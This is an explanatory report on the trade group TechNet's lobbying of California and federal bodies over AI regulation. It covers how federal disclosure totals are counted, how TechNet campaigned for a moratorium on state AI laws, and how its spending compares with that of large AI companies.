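Anthropic was probably still a member in 2025. If so, some of its dues probably helped pay for lobbying against a law it supported, though the amount may have been small and Anthropic may have thought TechNet's work on other issues was worth paying for. Anthropic also does not side with regulators on every bill. In August 2026, Ortiz and Johnson counted Anthropic and Amazon among the companies spending money on the industry's side as the legislature considered seven bills to regulate data centres.

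Meta, which SOMO lists as a TechNet member, would not tell the Sacramento Bee whether it opposed any of the bills then awaiting Newsom's decision. Its spokesperson said only that states had proposed many badly drafted bills that would stifle innovation. Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but by September had publicly taken a position on only one, about online age verification.

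A company can oppose a bill without taking a public position on it. In 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce registered their opposition to AB 566, a bill requiring browsers to let users tell websites not to share their personal data. Google took no public position, but it emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The bill's author, Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, didn't know about the emails until reporters from The Markup and CalMatters asked him about them.

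## Lobbying spending reported in Washington

The federal government collects a third set of figures. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation that employs federal lobbyists must report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It gives one estimate of its lobbying costs, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also picks codes for the broad areas it lobbied on, such as TAX or TRD (trade). Under each code it describes the specific issues, names its lobbyists and lists the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted. As in California, it doesn't have to say how much it spent on any issue or what position it took.

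### TechNet's quarterly totals

| Period | TechNet's federal total |
|---|---|
| Each quarter of 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| January–March 2025 | $570,000 |
| Each later quarter of 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| January–March 2026 | $370,000 |
| April–June 2026 | $440,000 |
| July–September 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The two January–March figures come from Issue One's analysis of the filings, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One is a political reform group that is highly critical of the large technology companies. The $440,000 comes from its next analysis, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That page mixes quarterly and half-yearly sums, but the $440,000 must be for April to June alone. The same passage gives $240,000 for Snap, which had already spent $400,000 by the end of March, so the sums can't be running totals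 for the year.

TechNet spent $810,000 in the first half of 2026. Its first-quarter spending fell 35 percent from 2025 to 2026, even though Washington was still debating preemption. Readers can look up the missing quarters in the Senate's lobbying database under TechNet's number, 69116. The report for October to December 2026 is not due until January 2027.

### What the totals count

Organisations that lobby on their own behalf choose between three accounting methods:

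- **Method A** follows the definition in the lobbying act. It covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and a wide range of federal officials, as well as the preparation for those contacts. It leaves out state lobbying and advertising to the public.
- **Method B** follows a tax rule for charities, so TechNet, as a trade association, can't use it.
- **Method C** follows section 162(e), the tax rule behind TechNet's nondeductible lobbying cost.

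Section 162(e) covers state legislation and attempts to sway the public on bills, and an organisation using Method C must include spending on both in its reported total. Suppose an association spends $100,000 on lobbying Congress and $300,000 on lobbying state legislatures. It would report $100,000 under Method A but $400,000 under Method C, and a reader could easily mistake the larger sum for spending in Washington. Method C can also lower the total, because Section 162(e) covers contact with fewer executive officials.

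TechNet's totals suggest that it uses Method A, though this is unconfirmed. Under Method C, a year's reports should add up to roughly TechNet's nondeductible lobbying cost for that year, which averaged about $890,000 a quarter in 2024. TechNet reported $370,000 for January to March 2026, far below that average, even though most state legislatures are in session in those months and a total that included state lobbying should be fairly high. The comparison is not conclusive, because TechNet may have spent less in 2026. Any of its reports would show the method on line 14, where TechNet must tick a box for it.

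Whichever method it uses, an organisation's total should include what it pays outside lobbying firms. Those firms also report their income from each client, so the same money appears in the database twice. For example, the Smith-Free Group reported $30,000 from TechNet for discussions of privacy legislation in January to March 2025. TechNet's $570,000 for that quarter should already include this payment. The same applies to its payments to Avoq and Crossroads Strategies.

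It is easy to make this mistake on websites that republish the filings. LegiList lists LinkedIn's own total of $240,000 for the first quarter of 2026 in the same table as $50,000 from each of two outside firms. Adding the three gives $340,000, which is $100,000 too much because LinkedIn's total already includes the firms' fees. Tech Oversight Project's *Lobbying Tracker* (2026) puts federal lobbying by large technology companies and their allies at $1.3 billion since 2020. That total includes outside firms' reports, so it is too high unless the group removed the overlap.

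Congress.wiki understates TechNet's lobbying spending. It counts four reports totalling $240,000, all from Avoq, one of the firms TechNet hired. That total leaves out TechNet's own lobbyists and every other firm it hired.

### When members must be named

The lobbying act could reveal which companies are behind an association's lobbying, because it requires a filer to name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to its lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. Google and Amazon, which have seats on TechNet's Executive Council, might well meet both conditions.

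But the filer can leave out an organisation that its website already identifies as a member or contributor, as long as it gives the web address on the form. This exception doesn't apply to an organisation that controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part", which would be hard to establish for one company among a hundred. TechNet has a public member page, so it can probably rely on the exception. The absence of Google's name from a TechNet filing is therefore weak evidence about Google's influence over the lobbying.

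### The report for April to June 2025

The moratorium on state AI laws was before Congress for much of this quarter, which makes TechNet's filing a good test of how much these reports reveal. In the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 20 July, TechNet listed 14 areas and four of its own lobbyists. AI appears in three of the areas:

| Area | AI issues listed | Contacts besides Congress |
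|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | AI; energy policy related to AI | White House offices, Commerce and State departments, two communications agencies |
| Computer industry | AI; the National AI Research Resource | White House offices, State and Justice departments, Federal Trade Commission |
| Science and technology | The National AI Research Resource; the US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department and its Economic Development Administration |

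The National AI Research Resource is a programme to give researchers access to computing power and data. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025, was the department's body for testing advanced models. TechNet didn't say what it wanted for either.

TechNet did not name the moratorium or H.R. 1, the budget bill that contained it. It listed only regional technology hubs, science education and workforce training under the budget code. The act requires filers to give bill numbers as far as practicable. Congress.wiki's *2025 second_quarter Filing* (2025) reproduces another organisation's report for the same quarter, which lists H.R. 1 under the budget code, with "AI moratorium" among the provisions.

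Despite the omission, TechNet was campaigning for the moratorium in public, and its lobbyists probably discussed it with Congress under the heading "Artificial Intelligence". The omission doesn't look like a special effort to hide the subject, because TechNet also listed the tax treatment of research costs, another part of H.R. 1, without naming the bill. Some of its wording seems to be carried over from one quarter to the next, since it still listed Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. A search of the database for "moratorium" would miss TechNet and probably other organisations that describe their lobbying as vaguely.

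A year later, TechNet's filings were shorter and somewhat more specific. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 July, it listed eight areas and named several bills, including the CHATBOT Act, the KIDS Act and the SELF DRIVE Act. It also added copyright issues related to AI. Three of the four lobbyists were new to the list. But TechNet again left out preemption, even though two members of Congress had released a major draft bill on it in June.

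### What TechNet argued on the moratorium

TechNet's public statements provide much of the information its filings omit. In June 2025 it published a fact sheet, *Get the Facts Congressional Pause on State AI Development Laws*, in which Linda Moore argued that a pause on state AI development laws would give Congress time to write a national framework. TechNet also claimed that states could still protect children and consumers, that small companies would benefit most, and that the public supported its position.

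The claim about children and consumers holds for general laws, such as a ban on deceptive practices, but is much weaker for laws written specifically for AI. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the provision would have stopped states from enforcing laws governing AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A bill like AB 1064, which has special rules for children's chatbots, would probably have been unenforceable.

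TechNet is right that a large company can more easily afford to comply with 50 sets of rules than a start-up can. But SB 1047 and SB 53 would have required little of a small company, so this argument works better against other state laws.

TechNet cited its own poll with Morning Consult, in which 76 percent of voters supported a single national standard for AI development. But the moratorium contained no national standard, so voters could want one and still object to suspending state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

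The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on 22 May 2025. In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a milder version. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes a five-year moratorium tied to federal broadband money, which would have let states enforce general laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. TechNet applauded both senators for reaching an agreement.

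The deal soon collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1 on 1 July. According to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), senators, House members and governors from both parties had criticised the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had failed. The vote fell on the first day of a new quarter, so any lobbying that day belongs in TechNet's July–September report.

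### What TechNet has sought since

TechNet kept pushing for preemption after the defeat, but put more emphasis on what states could still do. Its *Get the Facts The Need for a National AI Standard*, which cites polling from November 2025, called for "carefully crafted preemption provisions" and said states would still be able to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. It also argued that 50 sets of state rules could conflict with national copyright law and so weaken creators' rights.

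TechNet's position would leave laws on using AI to the states and laws on developing it to the federal government. States could still ban the use of AI for fraud, but California's SB 53 would fall under federal authority because it regulates developers. States would keep a real role, but they would lose the one that California's main AI safety bills gave them.

House Republicans tried and failed to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. Woods Rogers' *State AI Laws in Peril* notes that the order threatened states with the loss of federal funds and was almost certain to face legal challenges. TechNet called the order an important step but said Congress also needed to act. That makes sense from the industry's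 point of view, since a statute can override state laws directly and a later president can't simply withdraw it.

In a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for such a statute. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) stresses that the framework did not change the law. In its response, TechNet set out what it wanted from Congress: rules focused on high-risk uses and national security, technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a national policy that avoids conflicting state laws. It did not say how long preemption should last or which existing state laws it should override.

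Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most concrete proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. TechNet stopped well short of endorsing the draft, saying it should help advance a "long-overdue conversation".

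Congress had still not settled the matter by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Congress was considering a federal "floor". A floor is usually a minimum standard that states may exceed, so it would not give the industry the single set of rules it wants. The article describes the head of CCIA, not TechNet, as leading the industry's side.

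### What the AI companies spend themselves

TechNet's federal spending is small beside that of the largest AI companies. The figures below are all from Issue One's analyses, including Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* for 2025:

| Organisation | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Nearly $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
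| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Nearly $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| TechNet | Unconfirmed | $370,000 | $440,000 |

Not all of these companies are confirmed TechNet members. Amazon, which is one, would rank between Meta and Alphabet for 2025.

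The specialist AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly overtaken TechNet in lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2025, TechNet spent $570,000, about as much as OpenAI and more than Anthropic, which spent $360,000. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more than four times as much as TechNet, and OpenAI almost three times as much. Both companies now have substantial lobbying operations of their own and depend less on an association to reach Congress, although TechNet can still represent a hundred companies at once.

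Little of this spending can be linked to the moratorium. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) put Nvidia's lobbying spending at $1.6 million and OpenAI's at $1.2 million for the first half of 2025. Both companies therefore spent more in the second half, after the Senate had removed the provision. Meta already spent $24.2 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), which found that technology companies were lobbying on issues including children's safety, privacy, broadband and patents.

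The companies don't all want the same outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in The New York Times in June 2025, while TechNet was campaigning for it. Adding Anthropic's spending to TechNet's would therefore not give the total spent on lobbying for preemption. It could also count some money twice, because a company that reports under Method C includes the nondeductible part of its association dues.

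Spending through political committees is separate from lobbying and much larger. *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) reported that AI investors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had put an initial $100 million into Leading the Future, and that Meta had pledged tens of millions to its own committees. TechNet's own federal committee raised $29,250 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac*.
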